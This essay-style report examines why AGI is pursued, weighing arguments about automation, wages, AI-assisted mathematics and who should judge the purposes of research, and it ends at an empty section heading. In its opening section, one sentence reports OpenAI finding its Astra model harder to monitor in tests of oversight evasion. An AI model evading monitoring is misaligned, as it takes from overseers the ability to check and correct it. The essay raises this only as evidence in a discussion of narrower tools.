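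Even a perfect definition of AGI would not explain why anyone should want it. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) argues that people assume general intelligence is very valuable without making a case for it. Klotz measures value by how long a form of life lasts. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, and sharks have survived at least four of the five largest mass extinctions. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already face dangers of their own making. Klotz concludes that general intelligence may itself produce such dangers, so even an AGI that did what people wanted would carry that risk.

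The comparison is unfair in two ways. Klotz compares whole lineages, containing many species, with a single species rather than with the primate lineage, which is tens of millions of years old. He also picks lineages that have survived, though the great majority of species without general intelligence have died out. We have only one example of a species with the human kind, and it is still alive. Klotz acknowledges that intelligence has brought medicine, science and longer lives, and says he isn't calling for an end to AI research.

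His request for an argument is reasonable, even if the example of the horseshoe crabs isn't a good one. Klotz separates the survival value of intelligence from its usefulness and its moral worth, and hardly anyone wants AGI so that a species can last as long as the sharks. People want it for cures, profits or military strength, and for each of these, someone would have to show what generality adds. As Musser notes, a pocket calculator is superhuman without being general. Astra's results in mathematics and biology are evidence that a general system can be useful in research. But OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, so a hospital that only wants to read scans might reasonably prefer a narrower program.

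## Does the goal of replacing human work survive examination?

Jin and colleagues see replacing people as the most prominent goal of mainstream AI research, and they think its supporters rely on four claims:

1. Advanced AI will solve very hard problems, including global warming, inequality and its own flaws.
2. Replacing people with AI will free them from toil.
3. Replacing people will also raise productivity, which will make humanity prosperous.
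4. When AI does harm, the cause is usually someone who builds or uses it maliciously.

Jin and colleagues say openly that their replies favour the perspectives of vulnerable and marginalised groups. They also accept that AI has benefits and ask whether people could get them without the harms, so showing that AI is useful isn't enough to answer them.

### Solving very hard problems

The best support for the first claim now comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 results from about 4,000 open problems that the model had tried. About 63% were full solutions, and another 27% settled special cases. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, and they very roughly estimated the cost at $100 to $1,000 per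 result. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had wanted a proof since 1859. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had found the proof valid.

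Jin and colleagues object that the first claim confuses models with the world, an idea they take from *The Blind Spot* (2024) by Adam Frank, Marcelo Gleiser and Evan Thompson. Physicists developed the concept of temperature from people's experience of hot and cold, so *The Blind Spot* treats it as a mistake to consider a temperature reading more real than the experience. AI models likewise depend on human labour, knowledge and data, and on natural resources. Jin and colleagues conclude that nobody should imagine AI as an intelligence that stands above human experience.

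The new results confirm part of this. According to a specialist cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. People also wrote and vetted the formal statement that the proof had to match. The result also seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* points out, although most of OpenAI's October results did not need such expertise.

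But AI's dependence on human knowledge doesn't limit what it can do. A student depends on her teachers and may still prove something they could not. The results of 2026 show that, at least in mathematics, AI can do more than rearrange what people already knew.

Mathematics is also where the objection is weakest, because theorems are about abstractions. Jin and colleagues list language, the human mind, living cells and financial markets as things that no model can fully represent. They are probably right about these, but human theories of the cell are simplifications too, and people have used them to develop drugs. The objection is a good reason to test an AI's answers on real patients, but it gives us little reason to expect those answers to fail.

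The first claim also puts hard problems and social problems in the same category. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". A computer can check a formal proof within days. A new drug can also be tested, but this takes years and needs volunteers. Inequality has no agreed test, because people can accept the same facts and still disagree about who should have what.

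Global warming is partly a technical problem and partly a political one. An AI might design a cheaper battery, and engineers could measure its cost, but nobody can settle by measurement which countries should cut emissions first or who should compensate coal miners. A technical advance can still make the political problem easier, because governments have less to argue about if clean energy is much cheaper than coal.

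Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, assume that AI is already more accurate and less biased than human researchers. They argue that even an AI that understood people's values perfectly could not settle the political part, because choices about which questions science should pursue get their authority the way election results do. If an AI could predict an election with certainty, announcing the winner would still not replace the vote, since the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. This argument is about legitimacy, and it doesn't show that the AI would choose badly. They concede that human judgment can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests.

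They also want people to keep track of which findings someone understands and which are only verified. By that standard, the Riemann proof is unfinished. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks it as the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the proof, but it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it states without fully proving.

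### Freeing people from toil

Machines have already freed people from a lot of toil. Few people in rich countries now carry water or wash clothes by hand, and hardly anyone wants to go back. Full-time workers in industrial countries commonly worked about 60 hours a week in the late nineteenth century and work about 40 today. If AI could similarly free people from call-centre work and data entry, many would be glad.

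Jin and colleagues reply that replacing workers has usually freed people other than the workers replaced. They rely on *Surrogate Humanity* (2019), in which Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora describe a long series of replacements, from plantation slavery to outsourcing and gig work. Each time, the new workers were paid less and had less power than the old ones. When power looms arrived, for instance, factory owners replaced skilled weavers with women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control.

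They also argue that automation often hides human work. In the 1980s and 1990s, Bell Labs developed a neural network that read handwritten digits. Contractors for the US Postal Service did some of the processing, and the historian Harry Law found that playing down their part made the network seem to work by itself. Today, people label data for AI systems through services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Jin and colleagues say that describing such work as the machine's intelligence is an epistemic injustice, meaning that it wrongs people as knowers.

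Mathematicians are having a version of this argument. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of them have signed since June 2026, says that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI now publishes results under its name alone, while Anthropic has listed Claude as an author. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, thinks nobody should credit a human with one of OpenAI's solutions, even though the model used substantial human mathematics. But authors can correct missing credit by giving it, so this part of the objection doesn't show that replacing human work fails to free people.

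The history is more relevant, but in those examples other people took over the work, whereas a sufficiently capable AI may need very few people behind it. Jin and colleagues say the harms will persist "no matter how AI advances" if people keep thinking of work as a hierarchy. That claim would be hard to disprove. It would be more useful to count the hours of hidden human work that go into each hour of work an AI system replaces, and see whether the number is falling.

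A machine that takes over a job removes both the toil and the income. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that call centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

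The decline coincided with the spread of chatbots, but that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. The decline also isn't universal. The Straits Times reported in November that Philippine contact centres and related firms had added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association.

### How automation affects wages

The third claim also rests on history. Machines took over most farm work, and the descendants of farm labourers became far richer. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that such gains have never been automatic, and that they depended on which technologies people chose to develop and whether workers could bargain for a share. Jin and colleagues base most of their reply on this work.

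Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Automation shifts some of these tasks to machines, which reduces the demand for workers, an outcome they call the *displacement effect*. Cheaper production can offset this by leading customers to buy more of the same product or of others, which creates jobs. People can also offset it by inventing new tasks that humans do better than machines. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

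Suppose an insurer receives 100 claims a day. A clerk can settle 10 of them and costs $200 a day. The insurer then buys software that settles 80 claims a day, which leaves 20 for the clerks.

| | Clerks only | Expensive software | Cheap software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Claims settled per clerk | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Wages per day | $2,000 | $400 | $400 |
| Software per day | none | $1,500 | $100 |
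| Cost per claim | $20 | $19 | $5 |

Either program raises *average productivity*, the output per worker, fivefold. But wages depend more on *marginal productivity*, the output one more worker would add. A third clerk would have settled 10 more claims a day before the software but would have nothing to do after it, so the two who remain are in a weak position to ask for a raise.

The expensive program is an example of what Acemoglu and Restrepo call *so-so automation*, in which productivity rises too little to make up for the displacement of workers. Eight people lose $1,600 a day in wages, and the cost of a claim falls by only 5%. Acemoglu and Johnson give the example of self-checkout machines. The shop employs fewer cashiers because customers scan their own shopping, but food hardly gets cheaper.

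With the cheap program, the insurer saves $1,500 a day. If it cuts its prices and customers spend the money on things that people make, that spending could pay for up to seven jobs elsewhere at the old wage. If it keeps the savings, its owners benefit. New tasks would help the clerks more directly. For example, the insurer could start sending staff to help customers after floods. Even then, a firm that doesn't have to compete for workers could keep most of the value they add, which is why Acemoglu and Johnson stress bargaining power.

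Studies of industrial robots support parts of this account. Acemoglu and Restrepo found in 2020 that one more robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. In Germany, however, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that new service jobs made up for the manufacturing jobs that robots eliminated.

### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson's 2022 essay *The Turing Trap* takes its name from Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson argues that AI which imitates people makes them easier to replace. The trap is that they then lose bargaining power as well as wages, so they can't easily change the direction of the technology. AI that extends what people can do keeps them necessary, which lets them claim a share of the gains.

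Brynjolfsson asks readers to imagine that someone in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time. People could have had pots and tunics without working, but no vaccines or aeroplanes, because most later improvements in living standards came from new products. This part of his argument is weaker than it was in 2022, because an AI that can replace researchers might invent vaccines too. His point about workers' bargaining power doesn't depend on whether AI can invent new products, and it would matter even more if AI could do every job.

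He thinks engineers, managers and governments all have too much reason to favour automation. The United States, for instance, taxes labour more heavily than capital. The insurer's expensive program costs $1,500 a day and replaces eight clerks who cost $1,600. If that $1,600 includes the 7.65% payroll tax that American employers pay, the clerks would cost only about $1,486 without it, and the insurer would save nothing by buying the program.

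*AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) argues that AI design still centres on replacing human tasks, despite decades of research on human-centred alternatives. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) describes a framework with five kinds of technological change, of which only AI that creates new tasks is clearly good for workers.

### Economists who expect large gains

Some economists are much more hopeful. In 2023, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could eventually raise annual world output by 7%. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected AI to add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, or roughly 8% to 14% in total. Acemoglu's estimate the same year was at most 0.66% over ten years. He assumed that companies would profitably hand only about 5% of tasks to AI in that time, which looks low given what AI could do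 by late 2026.

These are estimates of totals, and don't show who would get the money. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) say more about that in *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey. They think the American economy could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces, but that about 11 million people (the range is 6 million to 16 million) may have to change occupation. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the two lowest-paid fifths of the workforce, while about 60% of the growing employment is in the two highest-paid fifths.

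Only about one in seven of the workers who must move to other jobs could do so with little or no retraining, which limits the chance for low-paid workers to move up. About 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it has an interest in an optimistic forecast. That makes its warning about retraining more credible, although consultants also sell retraining.

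### The evidence in late 2026

Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came mostly from companies hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs, so counts of dismissals leave out those who can't get a first office job.

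The institute suggests AI as a possible cause, but the decline began about a month after the release of GPT-4, when few companies could have replaced many office workers with AI. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and many technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. AI may explain more of the later shortfall than of the initial decline. The figure of 1.5 million also assumes that the old trend would have continued without AI.

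More recently, however, American job openings have risen, from a low of 4% of jobs in December 2025 to 4.6% in October 2026. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) notes that the increase was led by finance and professional services, where AI might be expected to replace people. But the hiring rate did not rise, and openings don't help workers until companies fill them. One month of data is also too little to establish a change.

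The gains in productivity are also hard to find so far. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. He called the signs that AI had made the economy more productive "debatable and not large". Building data centres adds to GDP even if nobody ever finds a good use for them, so the first figure is weak evidence of AI's usefulness. However, factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and productivity statistics may be slow to reflect AI too.

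*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, gives one reason for such delays. The scientists estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only about 25% said it had shrunk. When AI speeds up the thinking, laboratory tests become the bottleneck, so the hours one person saves may add little to the number of finished discoveries.

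Google and Google DeepMind, which belong to a company that sells AI, carried out the survey with MIT FutureTech. People are also poor judges of the time they save. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools are much better now, but the experiment still shows why measured output is better evidence than people's impressions.

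### Bad actors and ordinary harms

It is reasonable to worry about bad actors. Criminals and hostile governments use AI, and one person who used it to make a dangerous virus could cause more harm than any employer. Blaming misuse also suggests practical remedies, such as checking customers' identities or restricting dangerous abilities.

Jin and colleagues trace the harms to a mistaken view of science, unjust hierarchies at work and unequal economic power. They say that fighting misuse treats only the symptoms of these problems.

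In the insurer's case, a thief could use an AI system to invent convincing claims, which would be misuse. The insurer's own software could reject honest claims from flood victims because its training data included too few floods, which would be an accident. Even if the software worked perfectly and lawfully, eight clerks could still lose their incomes. Identity checks and better testing would not prevent this last harm, because it follows from the goal itself: the insurer bought the software to employ fewer clerks.

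So the fourth claim is false as a general rule, but Jin and colleagues go too far in the other direction. Fraud and biological attacks would remain possible in a society with fair workplaces. The comparison between America and Germany suggests that how badly the clerks suffer also depends on severance pay, insurance and the other jobs available, so a goal can be harmful in one country and fairly harmless in another.

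AI researchers probably don't believe the fourth claim either. Many of the researchers surveyed in 2023 took the alignment problem seriously, and that problem can arise without anyone intending harm. In a summary elsewhere in the paper, Jin and colleagues blame "mistakes and malicious use", which is closer to what many researchers seem to think. Even this wider version leaves out harm from systems that do exactly what their owners want.

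### Which claims depend on policy, and which on values

The first claim is the strongest of the four if it is limited to problems whose answers someone can check. The second and third hold only under certain conditions. Automation can make a country richer on average while making many of its people poorer, and governments have some influence over whether this happens. They could tax work and capital more equally, support people's incomes between jobs, pay for the credentials that growing occupations require, or strengthen workers' right to bargain. The evidence on robots suggests that policy differences between countries matter, but it can't show which of these policies would be enough if AI took over most tasks at once.

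Evidence also can't settle what work is worth. Suppose the insurer paid the eight clerks their full wages for life. Someone who sees work mainly as a burden would say the software had freed them, as in the second claim. Jin and colleagues, who define work as meaningful activity that people need to flourish, would say the clerks had still lost something. That definition includes unpaid care, so the clerks might find such work elsewhere, but not all of them would.

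David Cesarini and colleagues found in 2017 that Swedish lottery winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize, or roughly $1,100 a year for someone who won $100,000. Most winners evidently wanted to keep working, or at least to keep earning. But they lived in a society where nearly everyone else worked, and they owned their winnings outright. The clerks would depend on the insurer to keep paying them, and they could no longer threaten to strike if it stopped.

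## Should researchers judge the ends of their work at all?

Some scientists and philosophers think that researchers should leave the question of what their work is for to other people. The best-known defence of this view is *The Republic of Science* (1962) by Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who fled Nazi Germany for Britain and later turned to philosophy.

### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Polanyi asks readers to imagine a huge jigsaw puzzle that a group of helpers must finish quickly. If each helper takes a share of the pieces and works alone, few of the pieces will fit together. If one person directs everybody, the group can do no better than its director. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, so that each can see what the others have placed and decide what to try next. Scientists cooperate in this way by reading one another's results, without anyone planning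 the overall result.

Researchers still need a standard for choosing problems, and for Polanyi it is scientific merit. A result should be plausible, original and valuable to science. Its value depends on its accuracy, its importance for other research and the interest of its subject. Grants can come from the state or from private donors, as long as they go to the work that scientists as a group consider most promising. He thought that steering science toward any other purpose would only damage it: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it."

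Polanyi's main evidence is an episode from 1945, when the body that funded British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. He helped write the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. The Society eventually recommended seven new schools of research, and universities mostly ignored its advice.

One weak committee's failure doesn't show that nobody can steer science. In 1967 the Chinese government began a secret military project to find new malaria drugs, and it led to artemisinin, which has saved millions of lives. Polanyi could reply that finding a drug is applied science, but then his rule covers much less research.

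### Bernal's reply, and his mistake

Polanyi was arguing against a group of British scientists who wanted to plan research for the public good. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal gave the fullest statement of their position in a 1939 book. In an essay published the year before, *The Social Function of Science*, Bernal (1938) blamed outdated political and economic systems for the survival of starvation, disease, slavery and war. He did not think scientists could stay neutral by ignoring these problems, because science "unaware of its social significance becomes a helpless tool". Jin and colleagues make nearly the same argument about AI.

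The two men agreed more than their quarrel suggests. Bernal also admired how scientists cooperate through advice rather than orders, and wanted the rest of society to copy it. According to Times Higher Education, the planners accepted that nobody could run science like a branch of the civil service. They wanted people who understood both science and social needs to set priorities, and they wanted a balance between basic and applied research.

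Polanyi feared that such people would serve a political cause. The Soviet authorities suppressed genetics for about 25 years in favour of the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who promised bigger harvests. Bernal, a committed Marxist, defended Lysenko in the late 1940s. He had thought harder than most scientists about what science was for, but that didn't stop him from supporting one of the worst cases of political interference in research.

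### Kitcher's informed public

In *Organizing Inquiry*, a chapter of a 2001 book, the philosopher Philip Kitcher looks for a position between these two. He argues that truth can't be the whole aim of science, because there are endless truths and people want only the significant ones. Which ones are significant depends on what people care about.

He therefore proposed an ideal called well-ordered science, in which research follows the agenda that well-informed representatives of the public would choose. Issues in Science and Technology's *Science's Social Responsibility* describes the imaginary procedure:

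1. People with different preferences learn what each line of research could offer.
2. They discuss it, take one another's needs into account and revise their preferences.
3. Impartial experts estimate the chance that each line of research will succeed.
4. A neutral arbitrator draws up several possible agendas.
5. The representatives vote for the agenda that best reflects the community's wishes.

These meetings don't have to take place, as long as real decisions match the ones they would have produced. In *Reply to Helen Longino*, Kitcher (2002) says he offers this as an ideal, not as a way of governing science. His main example is the claim that only 10% of spending on health research goes to diseases that cause 90% of the world's illness. Informed people who cared about one another would surely not choose that split.

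The physicist Goodstein, reviewing Kitcher's book, preferred the existing system. He thought some scientists have an instinct for important questions, and the system is fairly good at finding and funding them. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, raises a more damaging objection. Democracy brings many of its benefits because people take part, and nobody is good at predicting what an imaginary assembly would decide. In a dispute over AI, a company and its critics could each claim that the informed public would agree with them.

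Keren also argues from property rights that if people may decide, within certain limits, how to use what they own, the public shouldn't decide how they spend their own money on research. This matters for AI because companies fund so much of the research. Kitcher answers that we should "resist strenuously" the shift to private research, because markets favour the uninformed preferences of the rich and powerful. That gives little help to a field where the shift has already happened, and *Commercialization and the limits of well-ordered science* argues that this limits his ideal as a guide.

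Still, Keren's argument doesn't settle the matter for AI companies. They build on publicly funded research and other people's writing, and they create risks for people who never agreed to them. The public therefore has a good claim to question their aims and limit some of them, even if it has no right to choose their projects.

### Does Polanyi's defence cover AI?

Polanyi admits that he has "merely set aside" the work of industrial and government laboratories. The philosopher Márta Fehér explains that Polanyi separated pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, from applied science, which seeks useful knowledge. A company that trains a model to do office work is doing applied science and has already chosen a purpose from outside science.

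If Polanyi is right about the harm of outside direction, companies and armed forces can cause it as easily as planners. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, thinks we should take a more moderate version of Polanyi's warnings seriously when the pressure is economic. Polanyi accepted private funding only if it followed scientific opinion. Private funding of AI doesn't seem to meet this condition, since most researchers in the UCL survey thought industry has too large a role in setting priorities.

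His defence does apply to some AI research. Neural networks were unfashionable around 2000, but a few people kept working on them because they found the ideas promising. A committee that ranked projects by their benefit to society would probably have rejected them. But the field's own reviewers often rejected them too, so the example supports leaving room for unpopular work more than it supports trusting scientific opinion.

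Polanyi's standard also involves judgements about purpose. He counted the interest of a subject as part of its scientific value, and he thought living things far more interesting than the objects of physics. So researchers who choose problems by merit already decide what is worth knowing.

### Nobody can foresee how people will use research

Polanyi's favourite example was a BBC radio programme in January 1945. As he told it, somebody asked him and Bertrand Russell about technical uses of the theory of relativity, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded that July. If they couldn't foresee a use a few months away, he argued, it would be absurd to expect Einstein to have foreseen it forty years earlier.

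Guston (2012), in *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?*, checked the transcript. The listener had asked whether it made "any practical difference" if relativity was true. Polanyi's answer was about medieval ideas of the universe, which concern Einstein's general theory, but the equation linked to the bomb comes from the special theory. Guston believes Polanyi changed the story to protect the independence of science. Seventeen years had passed, though, so Polanyi may have misremembered.

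Other people had seen the danger. The chemist Frederick Soddy was writing about "atomic energy" by 1903, and H. G. Wells drew on his work for a 1914 novel about atomic war. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932, thought of a nuclear chain reaction the next year and wanted to keep the idea secret. He even discussed it with Polanyi, who told him that somebody ought to do the research.

Guston accepts that Soddy's success doesn't make prediction possible, and we tend to forget the novels whose predictions were wrong. But people can prepare for a possibility without predicting it. Guston returns to the jigsaw and supposes that many of the pieces are orange and black. The picture could be a pumpkin or a tiger, so the helpers already have a reason to ask what they'll do if it's a tiger.

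How much a researcher can foresee depends on the project. Someone who answers a military call for proposals that mentions artillery targeting can foresee most of the work's uses, while someone who finds a slightly faster training method can foresee very few. People can also look too far ahead. In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann complained that ethicists start by supposing that some distant technology might arrive and soon treat it as a fact that needs attention now, at the expense of present problems. So researchers have a good excuse for missing remote uses, which are hard to predict, but not for ignoring uses that a sponsor has announced.

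### The ends belong to voters and users

Even when a researcher can foresee a use, she may not be the right person to judge it. AI researchers are a small, unelected and mostly well-paid group. If they withheld a useful technology because they disapproved of what people would do with it, they would be putting their own values above everyone else's. Heidari and Mohseni's argument that choices about science need a legitimate process applies to human experts as much as to machines.

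This objection is hard to reconcile with Polanyi's. He wrote that in the pursuit of excellence a free society "offers no part to the popular will", so in his view scientists don't answer to voters when they choose problems. Letting scientists choose the problems and voters choose the uses could combine the two views for a theorem, but not for a system that a company designs to replace call-centre staff, because choosing that problem largely settles the use.

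Voters also need to know what is coming. According to Richardson, Kitcher rejects both a science accountable only to scientists and "vulgar democracy", meaning majority rule by people who know little about the subject. Researchers are among the few who can inform the public, and they often learn of a danger years before the public does. By the time users can choose, the products are finished. In a 1935 foreword that Guston quotes, Soddy complained that universities avoided their responsibilities by posing, with "false humility", as society's "hired servants".

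Researchers also can't safely leave judging the ends of their work to a specialist committee. Kitcher belonged to a working group on the ethics of the Human Genome Project when its chair resigned. Carnegie Council's *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, a review of his book, quotes his view that disbanding the group kept scholars from raising issues the project's leaders didn't want to discuss. The leaders promised a replacement, but it never appeared.

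The objection does show that a researcher's moral opinion has no special authority. Like any citizen, she can tell people what she knows, argue for her view and refuse to do the work. Secretly sabotaging a project that an informed public had chosen would be much harder to justify.

### One person's restraint changes nothing

Soddy is a discouraging example. After the First World War he largely gave up his research for economics and social questions, and lost his standing among scientists. He failed to persuade the public that atomic weapons were coming, and physicists carried on without him. An AI researcher who resigns today can expect her employer to replace her, perhaps with someone less careful. If her whole company stopped, a rival or another country might continue.

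Weizenbaum answered that weapons work could not go on without computer professionals. He was right about the profession as a whole, but the work can go on without any one member, so restraint usually has to be collective. In 1939 Szilard asked other physicists to keep their results on chain reactions secret, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused and published. The following year Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German physicists misjudged graphite and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them, but a few people's silence may have mattered even though a rival was going ahead.

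AI staff can also act together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. This shows that a leading laboratory can't easily replace everyone at once. It isn't evidence that staff would threaten to leave over the purpose of their work, because these employees were defending the company's leadership and many had shares whose value was at risk.

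A researcher may still conclude that resigning would end her career and help nobody. This can be a sound reason to stay, but she can reach that conclusion only by considering what the project is for, who would replace her and what she could change from inside. The objection is therefore a much stronger argument against refusing alone than against scrutinizing the project's purpose.

### The critics have interests too

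People who call for scrutiny may gain from it. Professors compete with companies for staff and money, ethics researchers gain posts and grants when institutions take ethics seriously, and political movements gain recruits. Bernal wanted scientists to become conscious of the purpose of science, which he believed was incompatible with capitalism.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their arguments are limited by "the particular ethical and philosophical standpoint we choose". Their alternative vision rests on assumptions that many people would dispute, including that no worker's work is worth more than another's and that the values of work come before growth and productivity. Someone in a poor country who has seen growth bring clean water and hospitals might well put growth first. They also want AI design to support changes such as moving production from private to public or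 worker ownership.

Somebody could use this agenda to steer the field. Its appendix proposes measuring the diversity of AI research by first deciding which papers have ethical aims, and it lists the agenda's own assumptions as examples of what to look for. This is harmless as a way of studying papers. But if a foundation used such a checklist to award grants, researchers who already shared the politics behind the checklist would get more money and train more students, as in industrial selection. Others might come to treat a high "ethics score" as a neutral measure of good research, just as they can treat a company's benchmark as a neutral measure of progress.

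Jin and colleagues partly guard against this by disclosing their standpoint, inviting readers to argue from other standpoints, and seeking many visions rather than only their own. They also say that assessors should publish their methods and involve people with different perspectives. These safeguards would weaken if a funder kept the checklist and dropped the footnote. Asking for visions that are both diverse and ethical also creates some tension, because whoever defines "ethical" decides which visions count.

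Self-interest doesn't make a critic's argument wrong or a company's product useless. Companies have far more money and computing power than their critics, but a critic on a grant panel may have more influence there than any company. It makes sense to ask the same questions of both, and to press hardest on whoever controls the decision.

### Examining purposes without agreeing on them

Several of these objections are much stronger against a duty to agree on the purpose of research than against a duty to examine it. If every AI researcher had to accept one purpose, somebody would have to choose it, and Polanyi's warning about central direction would apply in full. An interested party would also need to capture only one goal. Researchers can fulfill a duty to examine and still disagree, because it requires only that they be able to say who is likely to gain from a project, who could be harmed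 and what would make them stop, and that they answer people who object.

Disagreement can even help a field. Kitcher recalls that when his family's dog escaped, the four of them split up instead of all searching the most likely route. Scientists face a similar choice. Suppose one method has a 60% chance of solving a problem if all ten teams in a field use it, and a riskier method has a 30% chance even if only one team tries it. If one team switches to the riskier method, and this lowers the first method's chance to 55%, the chance that at least one method works rises to about 69%, assuming that their successes are independent.

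Kitcher points out that self-interest can lead scientists to spread out in this way. Assume that whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and that either method is equally likely to finish first when both succeed. Each of the ten teams on the first method then has about a 6% chance of winning, while a team that switches has about a 22% chance. But this works only if the prize is open to every method. If sponsors will pay only for the first method, the teams have good reason to stay with it, however independently they think.

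Researchers need to agree on a few limits and on fair ways to settle disputes over shared money and computers, but they can do this without a common purpose. For example, biologists have never agreed on what biology is for, but very few would help make a biological weapon.

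## What ways of examining purposes have been tried, and do they work?

In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required every author to say what good and harm their research might do. Other institutions have tried to influence the purposes of research through grant reviews, public meetings and shared computers, and company staff have tried to do so by refusing to work. A fair test of these efforts is whether they changed what anyone built, funded or published.

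The methods also address different problems. A sponsor's interest may be hidden, a goal may be too vague to question, or funding may favour some researchers without changing anyone's mind, as in industrial selection.

| Method | What it could help against | How it can become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Impact statements and checklists | Vague goals | Authors write a few sentences that nobody acts on |
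| Disclosure of funding | Hidden interests | Readers skip a standard notice |
| Application-driven research | Vague goals | Authors name a use they never test |
| Several specific goals | Vague goals, and selection if money follows | A company lists ten goals and funds one |
| Public participation | Vague goals, and selection if participants control money | Organisers consult people after choosing the project |
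| Staff refusal | Hidden interests, once staff learn of them | The company adopts principles and later rewrites them |
| Public computing power | Selection by funding | Public computers run the same projects as private ones |

### Impact statements and checklists

The NeurIPS rule on broader impact statements was lenient. The conference promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, although it could reject papers on ethical grounds (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021, *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*).

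*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers opted out, as the rules allowed for work with no foreseeable application, including 25% of theory papers but only 2% of applications papers. The longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, had 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. In a small survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, most authors had spent less than two hours on their statements.

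Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely. Bias came up in 24% of them and effects on labour in 6%, and some mentioned only benefits. The statements got some people to think, but the research was usually finished by the time they were written, and neither study shows that anyone changed a project as a result.

NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. According to the copy printed in *FormCoach* (2025), a paper on AI fitness coaching, the conference rejects any paper without the checklist, but a "No" answer is generally not grounds for rejection. Authors therefore have a stronger reason to complete the checklist than to think about its questions.

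Conferences on language technology have had similar results. *What Limits Us?* (2026) reports that after two of them made a limitations section compulsory, only 95 of about 16,000 papers lacked one. Getting authors to write something useful is harder. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) studied the checklists from one of these conferences, EMNLP 2025. In its main track, 53% of authors dismissed the question about their work's potential risks. Authors who answered "No" to any question had to explain why, and 45% of these explanations were blank or no longer than ten words. In 281 of the 1,809 checklists, the answers contradicted one another.

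The contradictions are harder to excuse than the short explanations. Word count is a rough measure of an explanation's quality, since a short answer can be a good one, and some papers do carry little risk.

### Ethics review before and after the research

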